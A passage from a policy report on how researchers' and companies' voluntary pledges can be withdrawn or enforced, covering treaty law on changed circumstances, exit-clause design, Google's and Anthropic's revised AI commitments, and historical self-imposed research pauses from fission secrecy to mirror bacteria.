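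Sidgwick also pointed out that someone who promises a particular means has not promised to pursue the promisee's ultimate aim by whatever means seem best. A signatory who promised not to build autonomous weapons may come to believe that building them would make the world safer. Because she promised not to build them, rather than to make the world safer, her new belief doesn't ordinarily release her, although it may give her a reason to withdraw.

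Some people hold that every promise contains an unspoken condition that circumstances will stay much the same. Sidgwick objected that such a condition makes promises much less definite. The objection is especially serious for a pledge about AI, since everyone who signs one expects the technology to change.

A promise can also be overridden without ending. Liberman (2020) describes the widely accepted view that a more important duty can override the duty to keep a promise. A driver who has promised to meet a friend at the airport does nothing wrong if he stops on the way to help at an accident, but he still owes his friend a phone call. If an ambulance arrives five minutes later, he should drive on. A signatory who claims that an emergency overrides her pledge should likewise expect to resume it when the emergency is over.

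### Article 62 of the Vienna Convention

International law has a test for the same problem. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969, allows a state to leave a treaty because of a "fundamental change of circumstances" only if it can show all of the following:

1. The change is fundamental and concerns circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty.
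2. The parties did not foresee it.
3. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of what the parties still have to do.

A state can't use Article 62 to escape a treaty that sets a boundary, or to escape any treaty if its own breach caused the change in circumstances. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well-established customary law that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

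Hungary tried to invoke changed circumstances in the dispute that the International Court of Justice decided in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary later abandoned most of its share of the work. On 19 May 1992, as Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river on its own, Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. It cited the political changes since 1977, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law.

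The court rejected the plea. It accepted that politics had mattered in 1977, but did not accept that the political system was so closely tied to the treaty's purpose that it was an essential basis of consent. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform what each country had to do. The environmental developments were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty already had articles that let the parties take account of them.

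The 1977 treaty did not mention withdrawal. Because the treaty set up a long-term joint investment, the court inferred that the parties had not meant to allow withdrawal, so Hungary could rely only on the narrow grounds in general law. Hungary also pleaded necessity. The court replied that necessity may excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but the treaty is then only dormant. Much as with the driver who stops at the accident, the duty to comply revives when the necessity ends.

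The conditions in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties are useful for testing a claim that circumstances have changed, though no court will apply them to a researcher's pledge. They distinguish a change in what the pledge requires from a change in what the signatory could earn by breaking it. If a weapons company doubles its offer, the signatory could earn more, but the pledge still requires the same thing.

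### Why a costly exit can make an agreement last

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that an exit clause can make an agreement last longer, provided that using it carries a penalty. They studied trade agreements, in which governments promise to keep tariffs low without knowing how hard domestic industries will later press for protection. Under an escape clause, a government can raise a tariff temporarily, accept a penalty such as lowering another tariff, and then return to the agreement with its reputation intact.

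Suppose that a government values the future of an agreement at 10, which it loses if it cheats and the agreement collapses. In a calm year it would gain 1 by raising tariffs, in a difficult year 4, and in a crisis 15. The table shows its best choice at different exit costs. (In the full model the value of the future also depends on how often governments use the clause, but it stays fixed here.)

| Gain from raising tariffs | No exit clause | Exit costs 0.5 | Exit costs 6 | Exit costs 12 |
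|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm year) | Complies | Uses the clause | Complies | Complies |
| 4 (difficult year) | Complies | Uses the clause | Complies | Complies |
| 15 (crisis) | Cheats, and the agreement ends | Uses the clause | Uses the clause and returns | Cheats, and the agreement ends |

If using the exit clause costs 6, the government in a crisis gains 9 (15 − 6) and keeps future benefits worth 10, which is better than taking 15 and losing the agreement. If the clause costs 12, using it would leave the government with only 13 (3 + 10), so it cheats. If the clause costs 0.5, the government uses it every year and the agreement achieves nothing. If each of two governments has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis every year, an agreement without an exit clause has about a 12% chance of surviving ten years (0.9²⁰). With an exit cost of 6, the agreement survives, and the two governments together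 use the clause about twice on average in that time.

Rosendorff and Milner say a careful test of their model was beyond the scope of their article, but they offer some evidence that governments use exits more often when they are less burdensome. Governments can usually impose antidumping duties, which they justify by accusing foreign companies of unfair pricing, with less burden than using the main escape clause. They had imposed these duties more than 2,000 times since 1970. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that some agreements would never have been made without an escape clause, because governments would have been afraid to sign.

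Both points apply to researchers, but the reason for returning does not. A government returns because it wants access to its partners' markets, while a researcher who abandons a pledge to join a weapons company may never want to return. An exit clause helps researchers mainly by giving them an alternative to breaking the promise in secret.

That limits how burdensome leaving can be. In the earlier example, a signatory expected to lose 3 by breaking her pledge and had an offer worth 4, so she would gain 1 by cheating. If she would lose 2.5 in delay and embarrassment by leaving openly, she gains 1.5 that way, so she leaves. If she would lose 3.5, she does better by cheating. If she would lose only 1, she leaves even for an offer worth 2, which she would otherwise have turned down. An anonymous signatory whose only loss from cheating is her own discomfort of 1 does better by cheating whenever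 she would lose more than 1 by leaving. Organisers who can't detect breaches therefore can't make leaving very burdensome without encouraging cheating.

### Notice, expiry and defined events

Drafters can let signatories leave after giving notice, let the pledge expire unless they renew it, or name an event that ends it.

| What happens | Exit on notice | Expiry with renewal | Exit on a defined event |
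|---|---|---|---|
| A signatory forgets the pledge | Her name stays on the list | Her name comes off at the next renewal date | Her name stays on the list |
| She gets a tempting offer | She can leave, but has to say so and wait | She has to wait for the expiry date | The pledge still holds |
| The world changes in a way nobody imagined | She can leave | She can leave at the expiry date | She has no way out |

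A notice period gives others time to object and the signatory time to reconsider. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980), a state that wants to leave a treaty must notify the other parties and give its reasons. They then have at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. Article 68 allows the state to take back its notice at any time before it takes effect. Some treaties keep some obligations in force long after a country leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for another 20 years.

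An expiry date deals best with forgetting, because the pledge lapses unless the signatory renews it, instead of keeping her name on a list for decades. It also gives the drafters a chance to correct the text. If the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons had run for five years, it would have expired in July 2023, when companies were already selling general-purpose chatbots. The drafters could then have clarified whether "support" included building them. Rosendorff and Milner think that expiry and renegotiation burden governments even more than escape clauses do, but an individual might be able to renew with one email. However, an expiry date also lets signatories leave without giving a reason, so many people might let a pledge lapse that they would never have renounced.

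An exit clause tied to a defined event gives the signatory the least discretion and so is the hardest to abuse, but it works only if outsiders can tell whether the event has happened. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) model trade agreements in which such checks are possible but expensive. Governments in the model set tariffs freely below an agreed cap and have to prove special circumstances to go above it. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) consider governments whose political pressures are hidden from their partners, and favour limiting how soon a government can use an escape clause again. A rival's secret work on autonomous weapons would likewise be a poor exit event for a pledge, because a signatory could claim at any time that it had begun and nobody could contradict her.

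### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested over Project Maven. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it promised not to build or supply AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The list seems to have had some effect. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles.

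On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles without the list. Google now promises appropriate human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. They explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and said that democracies should lead in AI.

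The competition was real, but Google could foresee it in 2018. Eleven months before the principles appeared, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google probably did not base its promise on the assumption that the Pentagon would have little use for AI, since a Pentagon contract had caused the protests. The competition also did not change what the promise required, because refusing to build a weapon requires the same thing of a company whether or not China is building one. Refusing had become harder, both because of the contracts Google would lose and because of what it might think it owed its country. Hungary's complaint about falling profits failed for a similar reason.

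Google could better defend itself by saying that a more important duty overrode the promise. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people that democracies need advanced weapons, and a company that could help might reasonably feel obliged to. Google had also said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, so nobody could take the list as permanent. It also changed the text openly, so the press could report the withdrawal the same day.

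But an overriding duty justifies breaking a commitment only as far as the duty requires. Google could have made an exception for defending democracies against attack and kept the rest of the list. Instead it removed the whole weapons ban, for every customer, and the surveillance ban too. Alex Turner similarly argues that even if democracies must use AI to compete with China, Google could still choose which uses to supply. He also criticises Hassabis for telling staff that nothing about the principles had changed. If a company withdraws a promise but says nothing has changed, people who relied on the promise can't tell what they have lost.

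### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards the company would need before its models reached specified levels of danger. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind, according to a sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment, and notes that Anthropic kept the first policy's main elements until version 3.0.

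Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it will stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to publish risk reports on its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

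Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone; the research organisation RAND considered its own top standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

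Much of this was foreseeable, by Anthropic's own account. It says that when it wrote the first policy, it recognised that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by then, so it knew that help might not come. The trouble with the tests was harder to foresee, since Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. But that ambiguity is a reason to write a clearer threshold, and doesn't explain why a company should stop promising to pause once it has crossed one.

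Anthropic's best argument under Article 62 concerns the last condition. In 2023 it promised to pause "temporarily" while its safeguards caught up. If no company can build the required safeguards without government help, and no help is coming, that promise could require it to stop permanently, which might count as a radical transformation of its obligation. In February 2026, however, this was still a prediction. In its new policy, Anthropic warns of a world in which careful developers pause and the least careful set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

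The old policy also had an exit for something close to this situation. From October 2024 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The exit thus depended on a defined event and carried a modest burden, much as Rosendorff and Milner recommend. In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of citing this exit. It could do so whenever it liked, and the new version took effect on the day of the announcement. Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May. Most of these revisions may have been sensible, but a company that can replace its promise immediately can escape it with little burden, whatever other exits the text contains.

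*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In this report's terms, Anthropic withdrew the commitments rather than broke them, since there is no public evidence that it had reached a point where the old text required a pause. The critics still have a serious complaint, because a promise to pause is worth having because it holds when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. On Scanlon's second account, the people with the strongest grievance are those who joined the company because of the promise.

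Anthropic's defenders can reply that it warned people before any pause was due, explained its reasons at length, and kept the old versions online. It could instead have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. Anthropic says it considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders might have missed that kind of reinterpretation for years, whereas they can see an open withdrawal.

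### An exit clause for a researcher's pledge

An individual's exit clause can be short. This one combines expiry with notice and adds a single defined event:

> This pledge ends after five years unless I publicly renew it. I may leave earlier if I publish my reasons six months in advance and keep the pledge during those six months. A rival's conduct, a better offer or a new employer does not release me. The pledge does not apply while the law would punish me for refusing the work.

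The six-month wait and the public explanation discourage signatories from leaving. Some employers won't hold a job open that long, and few people would want to tell their colleagues that they are leaving for the money. A signatory could publish a nobler reason than her real one, but she would have to defend it.

Suppose a signatory learns that a rival laboratory is building the weapon she refuses to build, and her manager says it will exist anyway. Under the third term, the pledge still binds her for now, because the rival's decision doesn't change what refusing requires of her. If she decides that refusing no longer does any good, she can publish that reason and leave six months later, which gives her colleagues time to argue with her. If organisers believe restraint is pointless once a rival goes ahead, they should say so in the pledge and name an event that outsiders can verify, such as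 an army's announcement that it has bought the weapon.

Changing employers doesn't release her either, because she made the promise about her own work. If the new job includes forbidden work, she has to give notice six months before she starts it, though she can begin other projects at once. If her present employer wins a weapons contract and assigns her to it, she has to refuse immediately and may lose her job before the six months are over. The clause could let her work on the project during the notice period, but then every signatory at the company could work on the weapon for half a year without breaking the pledge. It seems better to warn people before they sign that they could lose their jobs.

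A law that bans the weapon makes the pledge easier to keep but doesn't end it. AI companies' promises to the Biden administration, however, would end once regulation replaced them, so if a legislature later repealed the regulation, neither the law nor the promise would remain. A law that permits the weapon doesn't affect the pledge, which was a promise to refuse work that was already legal. The fourth term applies only if the state compels a signatory to do the work, for instance by drafting engineers in wartime and imprisoning those who refuse. Organisers can leave this term out if they want signatories to refuse even then, but fewer people will probably sign. With the term included, the pledge is suspended during the draft, like a treaty during a state of necessity, and applies again as soon as the signatory is free to resign.

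## Research pauses that scientists imposed on themselves

In a research pause, scientists pledge to hold off on certain work while somebody works out the rules, and most of them expect to resume it. These pledges are usually short, and five years would be a long one. The influenza researchers who stopped some of their most dangerous experiments in January 2012 promised to wait 60 days. Scientists have tried such pauses several times since 1939, with very different results.

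### Keeping uranium research out of print, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, this might cause a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results out of print. They would continue their experiments and send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

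Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard's plan to withhold papers nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Szilard then needed only Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Joliot's team and Columbia were the only groups running the crucial experiment at the time, so Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

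Joliot's team had reasons to refuse Szilard's request for secrecy. Szilard had written in February that he might send a cable about it, but the cable didn't come until 31 March. In the meantime, Fermi had written about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, and the French had published the news that fission releases neutrons. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to it. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. If they waited and others didn't, they could lose the credit for their discoveries and the money to develop nuclear power.

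A week after the cable, Joliot replied that he would publish. His team's next paper estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and it prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors. That spring he asked Fermi to keep secret how few neutrons carbon absorbs, a sign that it would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, so Weart thinks Fermi's silence may conceivably have affected the course of the war.

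In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. He wrote on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council, a body of scientists that advises the American government. The committee circulated the papers by mail and told the editors which to hold back. Breit assured the authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date.

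Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission. The government had declined to act and told the physicists to censor themselves. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and says it was still nominally in effect in June 1945. By then there was little to censor, because most of the country's physicists had gone into war work.

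Joliot had to choose between keeping his results secret and getting credit for them, but physicists under Breit's arrangement could keep theirs secret and get credit later. France was also falling to the German army that June, which changed many minds. Nobody had to stop any research, and several of the physicists who wanted secrecy were urging the government to pay for more work on uranium.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

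In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, eleven scientists on a National Academy of Sciences committee, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* lists the main experiments as those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique, so the delay would apply to their own work too.

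The letter set no end date for the pause but called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The roughly 150 scientists who attended agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The pause therefore lasted seven months for many experiments and about two years for others.

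The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the moratorium was "universally observed". That is a strong claim about laboratories in many countries, and the main evidence for it is that no breach became known. No one inspected laboratories, and a biologist who tried a forbidden experiment and found nothing interesting would have had no reason to mention it.

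The best-known violation came after NIH had taken over. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, used a ring of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They abandoned the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but the press reported the story and it later came up at a Senate hearing. The list of certified carriers hadn't prevented the violation, but it made the violation hard to dispute.

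### Bird flu, 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. An American advisory board first recommended removing details from their papers, then reversed itself.

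Amid the outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a "voluntary pause of 60 days" on research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier acknowledged a fear that governments would otherwise step in, so the signatories were partly trying to keep control of their field. NIH, which had funded both studies, said the same day that it would observe the pause too, so a signatory who broke it would have annoyed the agency that decided on their next grant.

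Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, thought 60 days was far too short to agree on international rules. He was right, and the researchers extended the pause. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume work. In January 2013, the 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over. Fouchier said in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* that all 40 thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

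One study raised doubts about whether all researchers had observed the pause. In May 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin published experiments with hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs. The researchers said they had finished all the experiments before the pause began, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs*. This is possible, since papers often take a year or more to appear, but an outsider would need the laboratory's notebooks to check it.

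The official rules lasted much longer than the pause and became stricter. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) traces them from a framework that the American health department issued in February 2013. It allowed the department to fund such work only if the proposal met seven conditions. Epstein considers the first the most important. It required that the virus be one that could evolve naturally, so that scientists wouldn't create a danger that would never have existed otherwise.

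In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 samples, the U.S. government stopped funding studies likely to make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted three years. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, now bars federal money for a wide class of such work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the field, reads the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the signatories can no longer use federal money for the kind of work they had paused for a year while waiting for rules that would let them continue. The policy came thirteen years after that pause ended.

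### Gene-edited babies

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing genes, had made it possible to edit human embryos, and a child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations. That year Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined 16 others in strongly discouraging any attempt to produce such a child for the time being. A second group of scientists wanted to halt research on edited embryos as well. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but they did not object to laboratory research.

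In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, disclosed the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had not signed any pledge. The summit's organisers had told the world's scientists what they should not do, but few of those able to do it had promised not to. A few foreign scientists had learned of his plans and had not made them public.

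Chinese guidance had prohibited implanting edited embryos since 2003, but it carried few penalties. After He Jiankui implanted them, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

The calls may still have influenced other people. Only one group is known to have gone ahead in those three years, although many fertility clinics and laboratories could have done the technical steps. But most doctors would probably have hesitated to try an unproven method on a future child anyway, so it is hard to say how much of their caution came from the summit.

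### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror organisms "should not be created" without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

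Some of the 38 were giving up their own research ambitions. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, recalled that none of the 80 or 90 specialists at a 2018 workshop thought mirror cells were a bad idea, according to DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The following year, the National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to design and build them, and recipients of that grant later joined the warning. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had hoped to help create mirror life, has stopped her research on mirror cells, ZME Science reports.

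It is less clear whether everyone else has stopped. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. In a 2026 report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the research organisation RAND says some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal, but no one keeps a list of which laboratories have stopped.

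Governments have begun to take over from scientists in restricting research on mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of these organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, though universities that take federal money for life sciences must report it. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Governments elsewhere have done less. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but there is no binding global ban, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

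Scientists also disagree about how early in the research a moratorium should apply. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says a mirror organism is far beyond current science. He is among those in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* who consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Mirror molecules can make long-lasting drugs, and biologists have good reasons to build ordinary synthetic cells, but progress on both shortens the path to a mirror bacterium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten it considerably.

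### Short, narrow and handed over

| Restraint | Who could have broken it | Intended length | Who took over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fission results, 1939 | Two groups with the key experiment | Until further notice | Nobody | Failed within a week |
| Screening fission papers, 1940 | American physicists working on uranium | Indefinite | A scientists' committee, then wartime secrecy | Held |
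| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many molecular biology laboratories | Until the hazards were clearer | NIH | No known breach |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few high-security laboratories | 60 days | National governments | Held for about a year, with one doubtful case |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Until safe and widely accepted | Chinese criminal law, after the breach | Failed by 2018 |
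| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Until evidence shows it is safe | American funders, in part | No known breach |

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 suggest an argument about what makes such promises hold:

1. A short pause costs each scientist little, so few of them are tempted to break it.
2. A narrow pause leaves them plenty of other work and makes a breach easy to recognise.
3. Goodwill runs out, so a funder or regulator has to take over before it does.
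4. A pause with all three features will therefore usually hold.

A short time limit seems to matter more for getting researchers to agree to a pause than for getting them to keep it. American officials said in 2012 that researchers worried about an open-ended moratorium, so the 60-day limit probably attracted signatures. But the signatories waited about six times as long as they had promised, and the physicists' committee kept papers out of print for years.

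Keeping a commitment narrow has not reliably protected it. The organisers of the 2015 summit objected to one act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and He Jiankui did it anyway. Breit's arrangement was part of a wider scheme covering every field of possible military interest, and it held. Clear limits do help researchers who want to comply. The Berkeley physicists broke one by accident because they didn't know what it covered, and a committee that read papers before publication could have told them.

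The third premise has the strongest support. NIH backed the pauses of 1974 and 2012, and editors enforced the committee's decisions in 1940, whereas no one had any leverage over Joliot in 1939. But it is hard to count handovers as a cause of success, because a regulator can take over a pause only if it has survived until then, and Szilard's first attempt didn't last long enough for anyone to adopt it. Official rules also failed to stop He or the San Francisco team. The body that takes over must be able to withhold something the researcher wants, such as a grant or a place in a journal, and do so in time.

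A handover also changes what the signatories have promised. The flu researchers agreed to stop, and the 2013 framework set out how they could start again. That suits people who want to continue safely, but it would disappoint someone who signed because they thought nobody should ever do the work.

### Few laboratories and little to lose

Perhaps the handovers were incidental, and pauses hold when few laboratories can do the work and they lose little by waiting. The number of laboratories matters a great deal if one breach would defeat the purpose. If each capable laboratory has a 5% chance of breaking a pause in a given year, independently of the others, a pause involving two laboratories has a 90% chance of surviving the year (0.95²). With nine laboratories the chance is 63%, and with fifty it is 8%.

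This explanation fits He Jiankui, who had many possible rivals and hoped for fame, and the bird flu pause, at least for the first 60 days. It also accounts for the restraint on mirror bacteria without giving the signatories much credit. DeMarco reports an estimate that building one would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, so for now promising not to would require little sacrifice from almost anyone. Adamala gave up more than most, because she had a research programme to stop.

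The 1939 attempt counts against the idea that a pause holds when few groups are involved, since it involved only two and still failed. It supports the idea that a pause fails when researchers have much to lose, because Joliot's team thought they would lose both credit and money. The 1974 pause is the hardest to explain this way, because many laboratories could have done the experiments and some of the scientists who waited were giving up a lead in the most exciting field in biology. They may have waited because they expected rules soon and thought their rivals were waiting too.

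In these six cases, how much laboratories lose by waiting seems to matter more than how many laboratories there are, and a handover helps partly by reducing that loss. Breit's committee protected authors' claims to be first. A funder that stops everyone's grants at once assures each laboratory that others with the same funder aren't getting ahead. Six cases are too few to be sure, especially since people tend to forget pauses that nobody joined.

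### How far AI meets these conditions

A pause in training the most advanced AI models would involve few organisations compared with a pause in biology, because the computing power is so expensive. The AI Safety Index graded nine companies in the United States, China and France. Many more groups could adapt an existing model for a weapon, so a pause on that work would resemble the gene-editing pause that He Jiankui ignored.

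Delay hurts everyone who pauses research. Anthropic's six-week postponement risked only part of its lead over Chinese developers, but a wait as long as the flu researchers' could have erased the lead entirely. A few weeks' delay by one company is well within what scientists have managed, but the biologists had no investors to answer to and no customers who could go elsewhere.

The larger difference is in funding. NIH could take over the biologists' pauses because so many biologists depended on its grants. AI companies are funded by investment and sales, so a government can't stop their work by closing a grant programme. Even in biology, this method has limits. The American policy on dangerous biology can't stop privately funded research without new legislation, as its drafters acknowledge, and it places few restrictions on purely computational work, including software that designs novel organisms.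 Journal editors also can't do for AI what they did in 1940, because companies can release models without a journal's approval.

A voluntary pause would be harder to enforce in military AI than in flu research. NIH had its own reasons to want flu research to be safe, and it lost little by waiting a year. The Pentagon funds autonomous weapons because it wants them, so it is unlikely to hold researchers to a promise not to build them. A legislature could do that instead, or a university that refuses such contracts.

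A researcher's refusal to work on weapons is sturdier than these pauses in one way, because a single defection does less to undermine everyone else's refusal. Joliot's paper gave every physicist the number that Szilard wanted to hide, so the others achieved much less by staying silent. An engineer who breaks the 2018 pledge adds only one person's labor to a weapons project, and the other 5,217 signatories can continue to withhold theirs.

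## Professional codes, licences and oaths

An employer can usually replace an engineer who refuses weapons work. But in March 2007, North Carolina's prison officials could not find a doctor to help with an execution, because any doctor who agreed risked losing their medical licence. Researchers who break a pledge face no similar risk, because no organisation can stop them from working.

### What each one adds to a promise

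An oath is a formal promise that a person says or signs, often when entering a profession. A code is a set of rules that a professional body writes for its members. A licence is permission to do a kind of work, and the body that grants it can take it away.

Many medical students swear a version of the Hippocratic oath, medical associations publish codes of ethics, and American doctors get their licences from state boards. Engineering graduates in Canada swear an oath at a private ceremony that dates from 1925 and receive an iron ring to wear as a reminder. Only a provincial regulator can give them the right to practise.

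A pledge is most like an oath. Oaths tend to be short and general, and a code can supply the missing detail. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, written by the computing societies ACM and IEEE-CS, has a short version and a full one because "without the details, the aspirations can become high sounding but empty".

People who want researchers' promises to bind often point to the professions. Their argument has three premises:

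1. Nobody may do the work without the profession's permission.
2. A body hears complaints and decides whether a member has broken the rules.
3. A member who loses that permission loses their livelihood.

Members of a licensed profession will usually keep its promises, even if they no longer believe in them, because a complaints body makes a breach more likely to come to light and exclusion from the profession increases what the member stands to lose. A licence also weakens the excuse that someone else will do the work, because any replacement would risk the same penalty.

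A duty backed by a licence has legal force, so it is no longer a pledge. The professions still give some idea of how much that force adds and when it fails.

### Doctors at executions in North Carolina

The American Medical Association's code tells doctors not to take part in executions, but some have done so. The surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed four of them, and a nurse, for a 2006 article. The association can expel a member, but American doctors don't need to belong to it, so breaking its code has few consequences for them.

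The North Carolina Medical Board controls who may practise medicine in the state. On 18 January 2007 it announced that doctors who took part in executions would face discipline. According to the board's *Position Statements*, such announcements explain how the board interprets existing law and guide its staff in investigations and prosecutions.

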